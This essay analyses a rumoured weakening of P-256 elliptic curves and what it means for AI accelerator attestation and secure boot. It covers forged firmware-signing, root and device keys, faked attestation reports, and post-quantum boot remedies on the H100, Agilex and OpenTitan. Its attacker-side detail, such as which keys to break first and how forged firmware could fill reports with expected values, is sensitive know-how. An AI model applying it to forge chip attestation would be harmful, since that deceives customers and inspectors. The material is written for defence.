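Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concludes that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than believed. Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, expects the attack to run on ordinary computers, because a quantum method would pose little threat without a matching advance in hardware. On this reading, the phrase "immediate and widespread" was chosen carefully, because the attack may already be possible, but only for the few organisations that can afford it. The NSA also dropped its long-standing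 objection to combining a post-quantum method with a 256-bit curve when two computers agree on an encryption key, which Valsorda takes as a sign of the agency's hurry.

Ryan Hurst, who has worked on migrations of this kind, is less convinced. He points out in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (2026) that the NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and 3,072-bit RSA, so the advisory would have made the same choices with or without a new attack. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi also considers the omission of P-256 weak evidence, because the NSA dropped that curve about ten years ago. The timing has an innocent explanation too, since the advisory came out 30 days before 1 January 2027, when new purchases for national security systems have to start using quantum-resistant algorithms.

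Later reports favour Valsorda. On 3 December, Schneier added that a reliable source had told him P-256 "was broken", in the cryptographer's sense, and that other algorithms were safe for now. According to a news report quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), British officials confirmed that an undisclosed discovery exists but saw no immediate threat. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Zvi, 2026) attributes the warning to unpublished findings by both OpenAI and Anthropic.

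Accounts differ on whether RSA is affected. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed. He advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. The Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that the findings did not break 2,048-bit RSA (bloomingbit, *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048*, 2026). Prince may have been giving cautious advice, since both kinds of key will eventually have to be replaced.

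The most specific account so far is a rumour. On 5 December the mathematician John D. Cook wrote that people were speculating about an algorithm that cuts the strength of an N-bit curve from N/2 bits to N/3. P-256 would then have about 85 bits of security, and P-384 would have the 128 bits that P-256 was supposed to provide. Cook (2026), in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, puts the cost of breaking a 256-bit key at around $100 million, with rough calculations ranging from $10 million to $1 billion. If this is right, an attacker with enough money could forge P-256 signatures, while P-384 keys would be weaker than designed but still impractical to break.

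One faster algorithm may already be public. Researchers in Bochum released it in late October, according to kjfriedo, in *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*. For a curve over a b-bit prime field, its expected running time is

2^O(b/(log b)^(1/4)).

This grows more slowly than Pollard's rho as keys get longer, but it does not show how much computation breaking any real key would take. With logarithms to base 2, (log b)^(1/4) is about 1.68 for P-256 and 1.71 for P-384, and the unknown constant in the "O" could easily outweigh a gain of that size. The formula also gives no reason why P-256 would be in danger and P-384 safe.

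Several of these accounts could come from a single leak, because Schneier quotes Valsorda and Cook is passing on what he has heard. But Schneier also cites a source of his own, and Google's Chrome team plans to stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys in March 2027, a disruptive step it probably wouldn't take on a hunch. P-256 is probably weaker than its designers intended, but how much weaker is not public.

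### What this means for chips

The two routes would affect different chips. If the rumoured algorithm exists, using it to break a P-384 key would take about seven trillion times as much work as breaking a P-256 key. The H100's identity key, the GB200's switch trays and AMD's host processors would remain safe, but an attacker with enough money could impersonate an Intel host processor, which relies on P-256. A quantum computer would take only a few times longer to break a P-384 key than a P-256 key, so P-384 would offer little extra protection against it.

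Confidence in P-384 depends partly on work that only a few organisations have seen. In *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, Wang (2026) speculates that the NSA can be sure a surprise attack on 256-bit curves won't soon extend to 384-bit ones because it has known about the weakness for at least a decade and has had time to study its limits. Hurst has a simpler explanation for the NSA's continued acceptance of P-384, which is that the curve was already on the approved list. If Hurst is right about the list and Schneier's source is right about P-256, that acceptance is little evidence of how long P-384 will last.

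A mathematical break could also come with much less warning than a quantum one. Companies building quantum computers announce their machines and publish their plans, so outsiders can roughly follow how close they are. This warning is imperfect, because a government could build a machine in secret and better designs can reduce the number of qubits needed. The Google team's design needs almost 20 times fewer physical qubits than earlier estimates. Even so, a quantum attacker has to build a large and expensive machine before forging anything.

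Someone with a new algorithm may need only rented computers. The Information, as quoted by int08h, reported that OpenAI's chief research officer told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography, including discrete logarithms. Schneier expects this to help for only a few months, until open-source models catch up, and Wang thinks another model could rediscover the P-256 result within months to a year. A chip maker can't put a new boot ROM into production that quickly. The public might not learn of an attack, because contests such as ecdlp.live reveal only the breaks that people choose to submit, and a report with a forged signature looks the same as a real one.

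The algorithms that replace elliptic-curve signatures may also need replacing. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic released four papers on lattice problems, the basis of ML-DSA. One describes a faster quantum attack on ML-DSA and the related encryption standard ML-KEM, while the other three support the security of lattice cryptography. Martin (2026) reports in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the attack is purely theoretical because it would take more operations than there are atoms in the universe. But Anthropic said it was "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run. A manufacturer that fixes ML-DSA in a boot ROM with no alternative would take the same kind of risk it took with elliptic curves.

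## Forged firmware signatures and forged device identities

An attacker who could compute private keys from public ones would still have to choose among the three main kinds of key that an AI chip depends on. The manufacturer uses a firmware-signing key to sign code for a whole product line, and a root key to certify the identity keys of all its devices. Each device identity key belongs to a single chip. With any of these private keys, the attacker could sign false statements that pass as genuine, but the choice of key would determine what those statements could claim and how many chips they would affect.

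### What the holder of each key could claim

Someone with the firmware-signing key could sign their own code as if it came from the manufacturer. Every chip that accepts the key would run the code, because secure boot checks only whether the signature is valid. Rick Martinez, a vice president at the computer maker Dell, calls this danger "trust now, forge later" in an interview covered in *Post-quantum cryptography* (Stevens, 2026). A chip sold today will still trust its manufacturer's key years later, even if someone has learned to forge signatures with it.

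The forger also has to get the false code onto a chip, which is easy for whoever runs the server. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* assumes that attackers have physical or remote access to the GPU and can rewrite its stored firmware or give it new firmware. An outsider without that access could not load the code, even with a valid signature. Forged firmware is therefore most useful to a dishonest cloud provider or chip owner who wants to deceive the customers or inspectors relying on the chip's reports.

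The public half of a firmware-signing key is rarely secret, because it usually comes with the firmware. NVIDIA includes the H100's first piece of GSP firmware in the driver's public source code. A chip may use different keys for different stages of start-up. Someone who could forge only the GSP's firmware would control the processor that manages the GPU, but not the FSP, which starts earlier.

A forger with the manufacturer's root key could make an ordinary computer pose as any number of nonexistent GPUs, each with a valid certificate chain and a report of approved firmware. In the H100's confidential mode, the customer's driver and the GPU agree on encryption keys before they exchange data. If the driver accepted an impostor, the impostor would have those keys and could read whatever the customer sent.

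The certificate authorities between the root and the chip are almost as sensitive as the root. On the H100, the "provisioner" key signs the certificate for each GPU's identity key, so anyone holding it could also forge identities for GPUs that don't exist. NVIDIA could revoke the provisioner's certificate without replacing the root, as long as verifiers check for revocations.

A similar failure happened on the web in October 2026. *Trust Stores Are Dependencies Too* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that the certificate authority eMudhra had generated eight of its intermediate keys incorrectly, so anyone could work out the private keys from the public certificates. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026) warns that an attacker with any one of the eight could impersonate any website. Browser makers learned of the problem because the researcher who found it signed a short message with each key and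 sent them the results, which an attacker would have had no reason to do.

A device identity key supports the narrower claim that a report comes from one particular chip. Someone who could forge that key's signatures could also choose the report's contents. They could list approved firmware while the real chip ran something else, or give the chip's location as a data centre it had left months before.

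Manufacturers cannot protect identity keys by keeping the public keys secret. Chips return their certificates on request, and attackers can also get the public keys from old reports. Petersson (2026) points out in *Are Your Hardware Keys Still Safe?* that an ECDSA signature and the signed message are enough to calculate a few candidates for the public key.

The table compares the three losses, whatever the cause.

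| | Firmware-signing key | Manufacturer root | One device identity key |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim | This code is the manufacturer's | This invented chip is genuine | This report comes from that chip |
| Chips affected | Every chip that accepts the key, often a whole product line | Any number of invented chips; reports from all real ones become doubtful | One |
| Is the public key openly available? | Usually, because it comes with the firmware | Yes, because verifiers need it | Yes, in the chip's certificate |
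| Does the forger need access to a chip? | Yes, to load the code, but remote access may be enough | No | No |
| Could a verifier notice? | Rarely from the chip's own report; possibly from a separate chip's measurements | Yes, if it checks each chip's key against a trustworthy register | Only if the real chip also answers, or an inspector finds it missing or altered |
| Can the manufacturer repair the damage remotely? | Only where updatable code makes the check | Mostly, by giving verifiers a new root and issuing new certificates | It can revoke the certificate, but the chip then needs a new key |

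A register of individual chips is the best defence against forged device identities. Suppose a data centre's customer recorded the public key of every GPU when the machines were new. The customer's check would then reject a certificate for an unlisted GPU, or one that attached a different key to a real GPU's serial number, even if the certificate had a valid signature from the manufacturer root. The forger would have to break the recorded identity keys one at a time. The customer would also have to protect the register with something other than the broken signature scheme, or the forger could add entries to it.

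An ordinary revocation check is a weaker defence against forged certificates. It looks for certificates that the manufacturer has withdrawn, and the manufacturer has no record of a forged one. Whether the check catches the forgery depends on how the revocation service treats serial numbers it does not recognise.

The eMudhra case also shows that the repair for a compromised authority key takes place in the programs that trust it. *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) describes how Google blocked the eight keys remotely, without a browser update or restart. Many other programs carry their own lists of trusted authorities and needed new versions. These lists are often out of date. Nesbitt examined 29 of them in critical software packages, and 26 contained authorities that the browser maker Mozilla had already removed.

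A chip manufacturer would face the same task with its verifiers. Far fewer programs check GPU reports than check web certificates, but customers who run their own verifier would have to replace their own copy of the root. A broken algorithm would also make the job larger than eMudhra's. Only eight of eMudhra's keys were bad, so blocking them solved the problem. If the curve itself failed, a new root on the same curve would be as weak as the old one.

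### Why shared keys would fail first

Published estimates for quantum computers, all for 256-bit curves, imply that attacking one manufacturer root would take far less machine time than attacking the identity keys of many chips. Häner and colleagues at IonQ estimate that one attempt would take about 26 days. At that rate, a single machine could attack one manufacturer root in 26 days, but it would need about 7,100 years to attack the identity keys of 100,000 chips. At one hour per key, roughly the figure that Pappalardo and colleagues give for cat qubits, the 100,000 keys would take one machine about 11 years.

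Another design falls between these two. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) projects about 10 days per key for a machine with some 26,000 single-atom qubits. The table also includes the fastest estimate from Google's team, 18 minutes. The last column multiplies each time by 3.4 to give a rough figure for P-384, assuming a suitably larger machine.

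| Estimate | One shared key | 100,000 device keys | 100,000 device keys on P-384 (rough) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Häner and colleagues | 26 days | 7,100 machine-years | 24,000 machine-years |
| *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* | 10 days | 2,700 machine-years | 9,200 machine-years |
| Pappalardo and colleagues | 1 hour | 11 machine-years | 39 machine-years |
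| Babbush and colleagues | 18 minutes | 3.4 machine-years | 12 machine-years |

The first row leaves out failed attempts. With repeats, 100,000 keys would take IonQ's machine about 11,000 machine-years.

On any of these machines, an attacker gains far more by breaking a shared key than by breaking a device key. With the manufacturer root, the attacker can forge identities for any number of invented chips, for the same effort as impersonating one real chip. A rational attacker would therefore probably break the firmware-signing key and the manufacturer root first. The device keys might not last much longer, since a machine that needs an hour per key could break 1,000 of them in six weeks.

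The cost of a mathematical attack also rises with the number of keys to be broken. Cook repeated a rumour that breaking a P-256 key costs $100 million. At that price, breaking 100,000 device keys would cost $10 trillion.

Extracting a single device key from the hardware may be cheaper than computing it. Garrett (2026), a security developer, guesses in *What do we do with keys?* that extracting a private key from a TPM costs a few tens of thousands of dollars at most, and concludes that a P-256 key inside a TPM is still reasonable protection as long as breaking the curve costs more than that. A GPU's fused key may be harder or easier to extract, but an attacker who has the chip would not spend millions computing the key if a laboratory could extract it for less. Manufacturers, however, guard their shared private keys on their own premises, so computing those keys may be an attacker's only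 realistic option.

Google has already acted on this difference. *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (Google, 2026) sets 15 March 2027 as the date for Chrome's rule against certificate authorities' P-256 keys, and the rule does not cover websites' own keys. Hurst (2026), in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, counted 340 authority certificates with P-256 keys, and about 23% of the web's unexpired certificates depend on them. The likely reason for the distinction, which Garrett gives, is that whoever holds an authority's key can vouch for any website, while whoever holds a site's own key can impersonate only that site.

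The rule places a heavy burden on Google, whose certificate authority accounts for about two-thirds of the affected certificates. Hurst had earlier doubted that the NSA's warning pointed to P-256, but now says Chrome's decision supports Valsorda's reading. Chrome's decision is imperfect evidence about attackers' priorities, because a few hundred authority keys are also much easier to replace than millions of website keys. Google urges website owners to move their own keys off P-256 as well.

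The order could change if an attacker could reuse one large calculation for every key on a curve. The 100,000 device keys could then be broken soon after the first shared key. Petersson notes that it is not public whether the rumoured attack allows this.

The shared key may also use a different algorithm from the device's own key. An attack limited to elliptic curves would expose an AMD server processor's own key before AMD's RSA root, and an H100's identity key before the RSA key for its GSP firmware.

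### False reports from an honest identity key

Attestation can reveal untrustworthy firmware only if the attacker does not control the code that takes the measurements. In the usual design, which D'Onghia and Lioy describe, each component measures the next before handing over control. Firmware that passes one signature check with a forged signature therefore controls all later measurements.

If someone loaded false firmware onto an H100 whose identity key is still secret, the firmware could fill the report with the values a verifier expects, because NVIDIA publishes them. The chip would then sign the report, and the verifier would accept it after finding a valid signature, a genuine GPU, a fresh nonce and 64 matching measurements. The report would describe the firmware falsely, even though neither its signature nor the chip's identity had been forged.

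Some chips limit this problem by hashing the first mutable firmware before it runs. They then tie the hash to their keys, as DICE chips do, or put it in a certificate, as NVIDIA's ConnectX-8 network card does. If unchangeable code computes the hash, forged firmware cannot falsify its own hash, although it can still misreport everything it loads afterwards. A verifier would detect the forged firmware by comparing its hash with the manufacturer's reference values.

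The reference values are also signed. Someone who could forge those signatures could add the false firmware's hash to the list of approved versions, and an accurate measurement of that firmware would then match an approved version. The key that signs reference values deserves the same protection as the manufacturer root because it also covers a whole product.

It is unclear how well the H100 resists forged firmware, because NVIDIA has not published enough detail. Whichever processor signs the attestation reports depends on firmware that someone might forge. The GPU derives its attestation key partly from firmware measurements, so forged firmware might get a new key. That would help only if the key's certificate showed which firmware the key belonged to and the verifier checked it.

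On H100 boards with an external root-of-trust chip, that chip can provide an independent check, because forged firmware inside the GPU cannot alter the chip's report on the board's flash memory. This check covers the FSP's firmware but probably not the GSP's, which the driver supplies. It is also useless if someone can forge the external chip's own signature.

Replacing only one of the signatures would therefore still allow forgery. An H100 with a new post-quantum identity key but forgeable firmware could use that key to sign a false report. If the firmware were secure but the identity key were weak, the chip would run the right code, but an impostor could answer in its place. Valsorda writes more generally that authentication is secure only once a system has no vulnerable trust anchors (keys it accepts without further proof) left.

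### What old reports are still worth

Operators and inspectors may want to keep attestation reports as a record of what a chip was running on a given date. Suppose an auditor in 2032 examines a report dated 2026 with a valid signature from an H100's key. If anyone can compute that private key by then, they could have forged the report the day before the audit, with any date and measurements, and the auditor could not tell from the signature whether the report was genuine. D'Onghia and Lioy warn that attackers can collect signatures today and attack them once large quantum computers exist.

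If reports can be forged, an operator who followed the rules can no longer prove it from the reports alone, and one who broke them can dismiss an incriminating report as a forgery.

The nonce does not solve the problem, because someone who reads the report years later cannot tell when the verifier chose the nonce unless the verifier kept a trustworthy record. NVIDIA's service stores nonces for only 24 hours.

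A report keeps its value only if there is independent proof that it existed before anyone could forge it. A hash can provide this proof, because hash functions resist quantum attacks much better than elliptic-curve signatures do. D'Onghia and Lioy explain that a quantum computer would roughly halve the bits of security against finding an input that matches a given hash. For SHA-384 that leaves about 192 bits, far too many for an attacker to break. If an outside organisation stored a report's hash in 2026, a forger in 2032 could not produce a different report that matched it.

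The operator could send each hash to several organisations that are unlikely to conspire. It could also keep a log in which every entry contains the hash of the one before, and regularly publish the latest hash. Changing an old entry would then change every later hash, including those already published. A third option is a timestamp with a post-quantum signature such as SLH-DSA, and D'Onghia and Lioy list logs among the best uses for that scheme. A timestamp signed with P-256 would be of little use, since anyone who could forge the report could probably forge the timestamp too.

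Besides the report, the auditor would need the certificates, the manufacturer's reference values, the nonce and the revocation service's answer from the day of the original check to repeat it later. Most of these have signatures that could fail along with the chip's, so the stored hash should cover them all.

The timestamp also has to predate the first forgery, and if the attack is secret, nobody knows when that was. If the rumours about P-256 are right, a wealthy attacker may already be able to forge a report from an Intel host processor. A timestamp from December 2026 would not remove that doubt, but it would still protect the report against anyone who gains the ability later. The doubt is smaller for an H100's report, which is signed with P-384. Operators who want to rely on such reports in the 2030s have good reason to start logging them now, because they cannot backdate a timestamp.

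Logging a chip's signed report preserves it but does not show that it is true. If someone had already loaded forged firmware when the chip signed the report, the report would be false even though its date in the log was accurate.

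## What a firmware update can change when the boot ROM cannot change

A manufacturer that fears forged firmware signatures can send the chips it has already sold new firmware with a stronger signature check. The boot ROM will load this firmware only if it has a valid signature of the old kind, and it will accept such signatures for as long as the chip works. An update can therefore strengthen every check except the boot ROM's, which comes first, and an attacker who gets past that check can undo the others.

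### From the ROM upwards

If a chip's boot ROM checks ECDSA signatures on P-384 using a public key whose hash is in the fuses, no update can alter that check. Some server processors have a similar arrangement. *Intel® Boot Guard* explains that the CPU holds the hash of the public key for its first signed module and that nobody can update this policy. Boot Guard checks only the initial block of the server maker's firmware, and that block has to check the rest.

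The first mutable firmware is the earliest boot stage a manufacturer can change. The manufacturer can write a new version that verifies ML-DSA or LMS signatures, include a post-quantum public key, and sign the whole image with the old ECDSA key so that the ROM accepts it. After the next restart, the chip rejects any main firmware without a post-quantum signature. The main firmware can apply the same rule to whatever it loads.

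The new check takes little time and can run in little memory. The software company wolfSSL adapted its start-up program, wolfBoot, to an 800 MHz processor core in an NXP chip. Ishikiriyama (2026), in *Post-Quantum Secure Boot on the NXP i.MX95 Cortex-M7*, reports that verification and start-up took 5.25 milliseconds with ML-DSA-87, and that the program was 940 bytes smaller than the version that checks ECDSA on P-256. Azouaoui and colleagues cite work by Bos, Renes and Sprenkels that reduced the working memory for checking the strongest variant of Dilithium, the scheme that became ML-DSA, from 12 kilobytes to 3, though the check then took 50 milliseconds instead of 21.

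An attacker who can forge the manufacturer's ECDSA signatures can copy the updated first mutable firmware, delete the post-quantum check, sign the altered copy and write it to the chip's flash memory. At the next restart, the ROM accepts the forged signature and runs the copy, which then loads any main firmware the attacker chooses. *Post-Quantum Secure Boot on OpenTitan* (2024) gives the same warning about a ROM that can verify only ECDSA. For this reason, D'Onghia and Lioy recommend post-quantum checks as early as possible in the start-up process.

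The update still stops attackers who cannot replace the first mutable firmware. If the H100's FSP firmware, which is stored in flash memory, required a post-quantum signature on the GSP firmware that the driver supplies, an intruder who could change the driver's files but not the flash would be unable to load modified GSP firmware. The update would also remain effective if the ROM used RSA and the attack worked only on elliptic curves. It offers much less protection against a chip's owner, who can open the server and rewrite the flash.

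The timing of an update matters because the chip uses the same signature check to decide whether to accept it. Once signatures can be forged, someone may have installed false firmware before the genuine update arrives. That firmware could report the new version number without installing the update. An honest operator could recover by writing a genuine image directly to the flash, after comparing its hash with one from a source that does not depend on the broken signature. But a remote customer or inspector could not easily confirm that the operator had done so.

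Recovery might also fail if the false firmware had permission to write fuses. The firmware could permanently revoke the manufacturer's keys or raise the chip's minimum version number so high that the ROM would reject every genuine image.

If a ROM also hashes the first mutable firmware before running it, verifiers may detect a substitution that the signature check missed. The chip still needs an unforgeable identity key to report the hash, and providing that key is a separate problem from checking firmware.

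### Second signatures, spare keys and version counters

A manufacturer could sign the first mutable firmware twice, with an ECDSA signature for the ROM to check and a post-quantum signature for later code to check. The second check is reliable only if the first-stage firmware cannot control the later code. On a single chip it usually can, because forged first-stage firmware can load later code that omits the check, or give the genuine later code a clean copy of the first-stage image to verify.

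Software on another machine can meet this condition for files that pass through it. A customer's driver could require an ML-DSA signature on the H100's GSP firmware before sending it to the GPU. This would protect the customer from a tampered download, but the driver could not tell whether the FSP was already running forged code.

A chip can also require both signatures at the same stage. Altera, which makes programmable chips, lists an add-on security block that uses ECDSA and ML-DSA together. A forger then has to break both schemes, which protects against a flaw in the newer one. The block is available for Altera's Agilex 3 and Agilex 5 chips, and its maker built it from digital logic, without hidden software. But if a customer loads the block as part of the chip's configuration, anyone who can forge the configuration can leave the block out.

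Spare key slots address a different problem, the loss of one key. Sylvain Guilley, chief technology officer of the chip-security company Secure-IC, says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Keeping Security Algorithms Current Is Getting Harder* that the company's designs allow several keys so that there are backups if one is compromised. Intel's (2023) security guide for Altera's Agilex 7 describes several root keys, as well as numbered fuses that cancel signing keys below the root. If someone steals a signing key, the owner cancels its number and signs with another key. But cancelling a signing key achieves nothing if an attacker can compute the root's private key, because the attacker can then approve a new signing key with an uncancelled number.

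An unused root key can delay an attacker even on a weakened curve. The fuses contain only a hash of its public half, so an attacker cannot start computing the private half until the manufacturer publishes the public key with a firmware release. A fresh P-256 key would then last about 41 days on average against IonQ's proposed quantum computer, but less than half an hour against the machine that Google's team describes. Every replacement uses up a slot. The chip also accepts forgeries signed with the previous key until an update cancels that key, and a dishonest operator would not install the update.

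Version counters, also called anti-rollback counters, stop an attacker from reinstalling older genuine firmware. That firmware still has a valid signature but lacks the new post-quantum check, so an attacker who reinstalled it could then load forged firmware above it. The manufacturer gives each release a security version number, and the chip rejects any image whose number is below the value in its fuses. The Agilex 7 has four such counters, each with values from 0 to 63. A manufacturer that raises the number for every release will eventually run out, and an operator cannot return to an earlier version if the new one causes trouble.

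The anti-rollback counter works only while attackers cannot sign new images, since a forger can write any version number into an image before signing it. A manufacturer that adds a post-quantum check to later stages should raise the counter at the same time, but the counter cannot protect the first stage from a forger.

### Hashes and shared secrets instead of signatures

A ROM could verify the first mutable firmware without a signature by comparing its hash with one stored in fuses. An attacker would then have to find a different image with the same SHA-384 hash, which is far beyond even a large quantum computer. The approved image could be a small program that only checks a post-quantum signature on the next stage. It would act as an extension of the ROM, and the manufacturer could still update everything that loads after it.

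This is the strongest partial remedy, but it needs a ROM that can already compare image hashes. Burning extra fuses will not make a ROM that hashes only the public key hash the firmware too. The chip also needs 384 spare fuse bits, and someone trustworthy has to set them before an attacker takes control. The fuse setting would also have to disable the old signature check, or a forger could still use it.

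Any mistake in the approved image would be permanent. One danger is fault injection, in which an attacker disturbs a chip's voltage or clock so that it skips an instruction, such as the one that rejects a bad signature. Azouaoui and colleagues counted 17 papers on such attacks against ML-DSA from 2016 to 2024, and three on attacks against hash-based schemes. The difference may only reflect how much attention researchers paid to ML-DSA, but it gives a designer writing unpatchable code some reason to prefer hash-based schemes.

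Symmetric authentication codes, like the one Nertney describes on the V100, also avoid elliptic curves. The manufacturer and the chip each compute a short code from the firmware with the same secret key, and the chip compares the results. A quantum computer gives an attacker little help against a 256-bit key.

Anyone who can check an authentication code can also create one, so if a whole product line shares the secret, an attacker who extracts it from one chip can forge firmware for all of them. Giving each chip its own secret limits the damage to that chip, but the manufacturer then has to keep a register of secrets and compute a separate code for every chip and release. Storing the codes is manageable, since 100,000 codes of 48 bytes each take 4.8 megabytes, but protecting the register would be harder. A ROM designed only for signatures also would not check the codes.

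Firmware encryption doesn't fill this gap. Frost explains in *Security* that the Agilex 5 decrypts its configuration file with AES in counter mode. In this mode, flipping a bit in the encrypted file flips the same bit in the decrypted one. An attacker who knew the original contents could therefore alter them without the key. Altera's tools sign the file after encrypting it, and the signature reveals any alteration.

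Some chips can be changed more than others because their designers planned for it. Guilley says that a one-time-programmable flag can select the algorithm for provisioning, the step that loads keys and sets who may change the chip. In the same article, Nicole Fern, a security analyst at Keysight EDA, mentions patches for ROM code. Both options require circuits or code built into the chip from the start. The NVIDIA documents discussed earlier describe neither option for the H100.

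### A separate chip that checks first

On H100 boards with an external root-of-trust chip, that chip checks the FSP's firmware before the GPU does. If the external chip's own firmware performs the check, NVIDIA could update that firmware to require a post-quantum signature as well. The GPU's ROM would still accept a forged ECDSA signature, but the external chip would block the forged image before it reached the ROM.

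This works only if every path to the GPU's firmware goes through the external chip. An attacker who rewires the flash memory, or replaces the external chip with a copy that doesn't enforce the new rule, bypasses the protection. The protection also wouldn't cover the GSP's firmware. It would be more useful to a cloud company guarding against remote intruders than to an inspector worried about tampering by the company itself.

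The external chip also has a start-up process, and NVIDIA does not document which type of signature its ROM checks. If it is also an elliptic-curve signature, an attacker could forge the external chip's firmware first and remove the new rule. The manufacturer could instead replace the external chip with one whose ROM checks post-quantum signatures. This would be cheaper than replacing a GPU, but technicians would have to rework each board, and NVIDIA would have to confirm that the GPU works with the new chip.

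### New algorithms above an old ROM: Altera's Agilex

Altera's Agilex chips are a useful test case because Altera publishes more about their start-up checks than NVIDIA does about the H100's. They are field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the owner can rearrange by loading a configuration file, called a bitstream, at each start. Altera has separated from Intel, but many manuals still carry Intel's name.

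Every Agilex contains a security processor called the Secure Device Manager (SDM). Altera's *Addressing PQC and CRA with Crypto-Agile Security in Agilex™ Devices* describes how the chip starts:

1. The SDM's boot ROM authenticates the SDM's firmware.
2. That firmware, which Altera can update, authenticates the owner's bitstream and configures the FPGA. It can use newer algorithms than the ROM does.
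3. Once the FPGA is running, the SDM offers it further services, including attestation and checks on later software.

Altera says only that the ROM uses "a robust authentication scheme", but Intel's guide to the Agilex 7 reproduces the results of an integrity check on a sample bitstream. In that sample, the firmware section has two chains of signatures, and all the keys in both are on P-384. One chain has the same root as the owner's other files. The other chain's root appears only on the firmware, so that root is presumably Intel's.

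Intel also states that all Intel firmware on the Stratix 10, the Agilex's predecessor, has to pass ECDSA authentication. Intel's *Design Security Differences* lists 256-bit and 384-bit ECDSA for boot code on the Agilex 5, and Frost's diagram of that chip's SDM shows ECDSA circuits but no post-quantum ones. The ROMs in the Agilex 7 and the original Agilex 5 therefore almost certainly check elliptic-curve signatures, and will keep doing so whatever firmware Altera releases.

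Altera's comparison of its four current families supports this conclusion. All four have updatable security, and customers can add post-quantum functions to any of them by loading extra circuits into the programmable part. But "PQC Native Boot" is available only in selected versions of the Agilex 3 and 5. If a firmware update could provide it, Altera would have little reason to withhold it from the high-end Agilex 7 and 9.

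The guide also shows owners how to add their own signature to the SDM's firmware. If a chip requires both signatures, a forger needs the owner's private key as well as Altera's. This makes forgery harder where each key is very hard to break, and breaking Altera's key no longer exposes every customer at once. The second signature doesn't help when the owner is the suspected forger.

Updates have changed other limits in the Agilex. Intel's *Quartus® Prime Pro Edition* (2025) records that the Agilex 5 used to fail when a block of signatures exceeded 4 kilobytes, and that new firmware raised the limit to 36 kilobytes. A single ML-DSA-87 signature takes 4,627 bytes, which is over the old limit. Intel doesn't give post-quantum signatures as the reason for the change. Older firmware on other chips could have similar limits.

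Other companies add checks later in the boot process. On the Agilex 5, wolfSSL's wolfBoot works within the existing boot process and verifies the Linux operating system before starting it, according to *wolfBoot Adds Secure Boot Support for Altera Agilex 5* (Ishikiriyama, 2026). On AMD's Versal, another programmable chip, wolfBoot uses ML-DSA-87 to verify every image it loads, according to *Post-Quantum Signed and Encrypted Boot on AMD Versal with wolfBoot* (Ishikiriyama, 2026). In both cases an earlier stage has to start wolfBoot, so its checks are only as reliable as that stage.

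Altera needed new versions of its chips to move the post-quantum check to the start of boot. Altera (2026) announced in September that Agilex 3 and 5 chips with post-quantum secure boot were shipping. Ivezic (2026), in *Altera Ships ML-DSA Secure Boot on Agilex 3 and 5 FPGAs*, identifies the algorithm as ML-DSA and places it in the hardware root of trust. A year earlier, Hertz (2025), in *At Its Innovators Day Event, Altera Unveils Expanded Agilex FPGA Portfolio*, had reported that all Agilex 5 D-Series chips would have post-quantum secure boot. Altera's own comparison limits the feature to selected versions, so buyers need to check the exact part number.

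They should also ask whether the new ROM rejects firmware that has only an ECDSA signature. Altera's announcement does not settle this. A ROM that accepted either kind of signature would be no safer than the old one, because a forger would choose the weaker kind.

### A post-quantum check inside the ROM: OpenTitan

OpenTitan, an open-source design for root-of-trust chips, included a post-quantum signature check in its ROM from the first samples of its "Earl Grey" chip in 2024. The check uses SPHINCS+, the hash-based scheme that NIST standardised as SLH-DSA. If the chip's settings make the ROM require the hash-based signature, an attacker who can forge ECDSA signatures cannot replace the first mutable firmware.

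The engineers had only 32 kilobytes of ROM. A SPHINCS+ public key and signature take about 8 kilobytes, compared with about 5 for ML-DSA-65, which leaves less space for the firmware. They accepted this because SPHINCS+ needed less code and working memory, and because they considered a mathematical break of lattice schemes more likely. They pointed to SIKE, a scheme that reached the late stages of NIST's competition and withstood years of analysis before researchers broke it.

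LMS would have made the signatures about a quarter of the size and probably halved the checking time. The team rejected it because it relies on one-time keys. If a manufacturer restored its signing system from an old backup and reused one of these keys, the signature check could become insecure, and no update can replace that check.

The team's speed measurements also matter for older chips. OpenTitan has a circuit for SHAKE, the hash function in its first version of SPHINCS+. The engineers estimate that the circuit takes about 3% of the time software would. Azouaoui and colleagues point out that firmware updates cannot add such circuits. But many existing security processors already have hash circuits, including the Agilex 5's for SHA-2, and few have circuits for lattice arithmetic. A manufacturer adding a post-quantum check by update may therefore find a hash-based scheme faster than its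 reputation suggests.

OpenTitan also shows a drawback of committing to a signature scheme early. Its first chips verify signatures made with a version of SPHINCS+ from before NIST finished the standard. The team planned to follow the final standard in later chips and to change the hash function from SHAKE to SHA-2. Anyone who signs firmware for both generations has to maintain two variants of the scheme for as long as the older chips stay in use.

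### A proposal without public-key signatures

MME Consortium's *Enabling Post-Quantum Security on Non-Post-Quantum Devices* says existing chips can gain a quantum-resistant start-up check without new hardware. It presents PROTECT, a system that Matt Areno of Rickert-Areno Engineering and Jim Plusquellic of IC-Safety developed for FPGAs. PROTECT uses only symmetric encryption, hashes and a physically unclonable function (PUF), a circuit whose output is unique to each chip because it depends on tiny manufacturing differences.

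The owner first encrypts the bitstream with an AES key and sets up the chip in a trusted facility. At each start, PROTECT does the following:

1. It computes two hashes of the encrypted bitstream, using functions with different block sizes.
2. It combines the first hash with stored values and feeds the result to the PUF.
3. It combines the PUF's response with the second hash to produce a pool of random-looking bits.
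4. It combines this pool with another stored value to recover the AES key, and uses the key to decrypt the bitstream.

If an attacker changes the encrypted bitstream, both hashes change, so the chip computes the wrong key and decryption produces nothing usable. A lock, which can be as simple as a set of fuses, prevents an attacker from returning the chip to set-up mode and approving a different bitstream.

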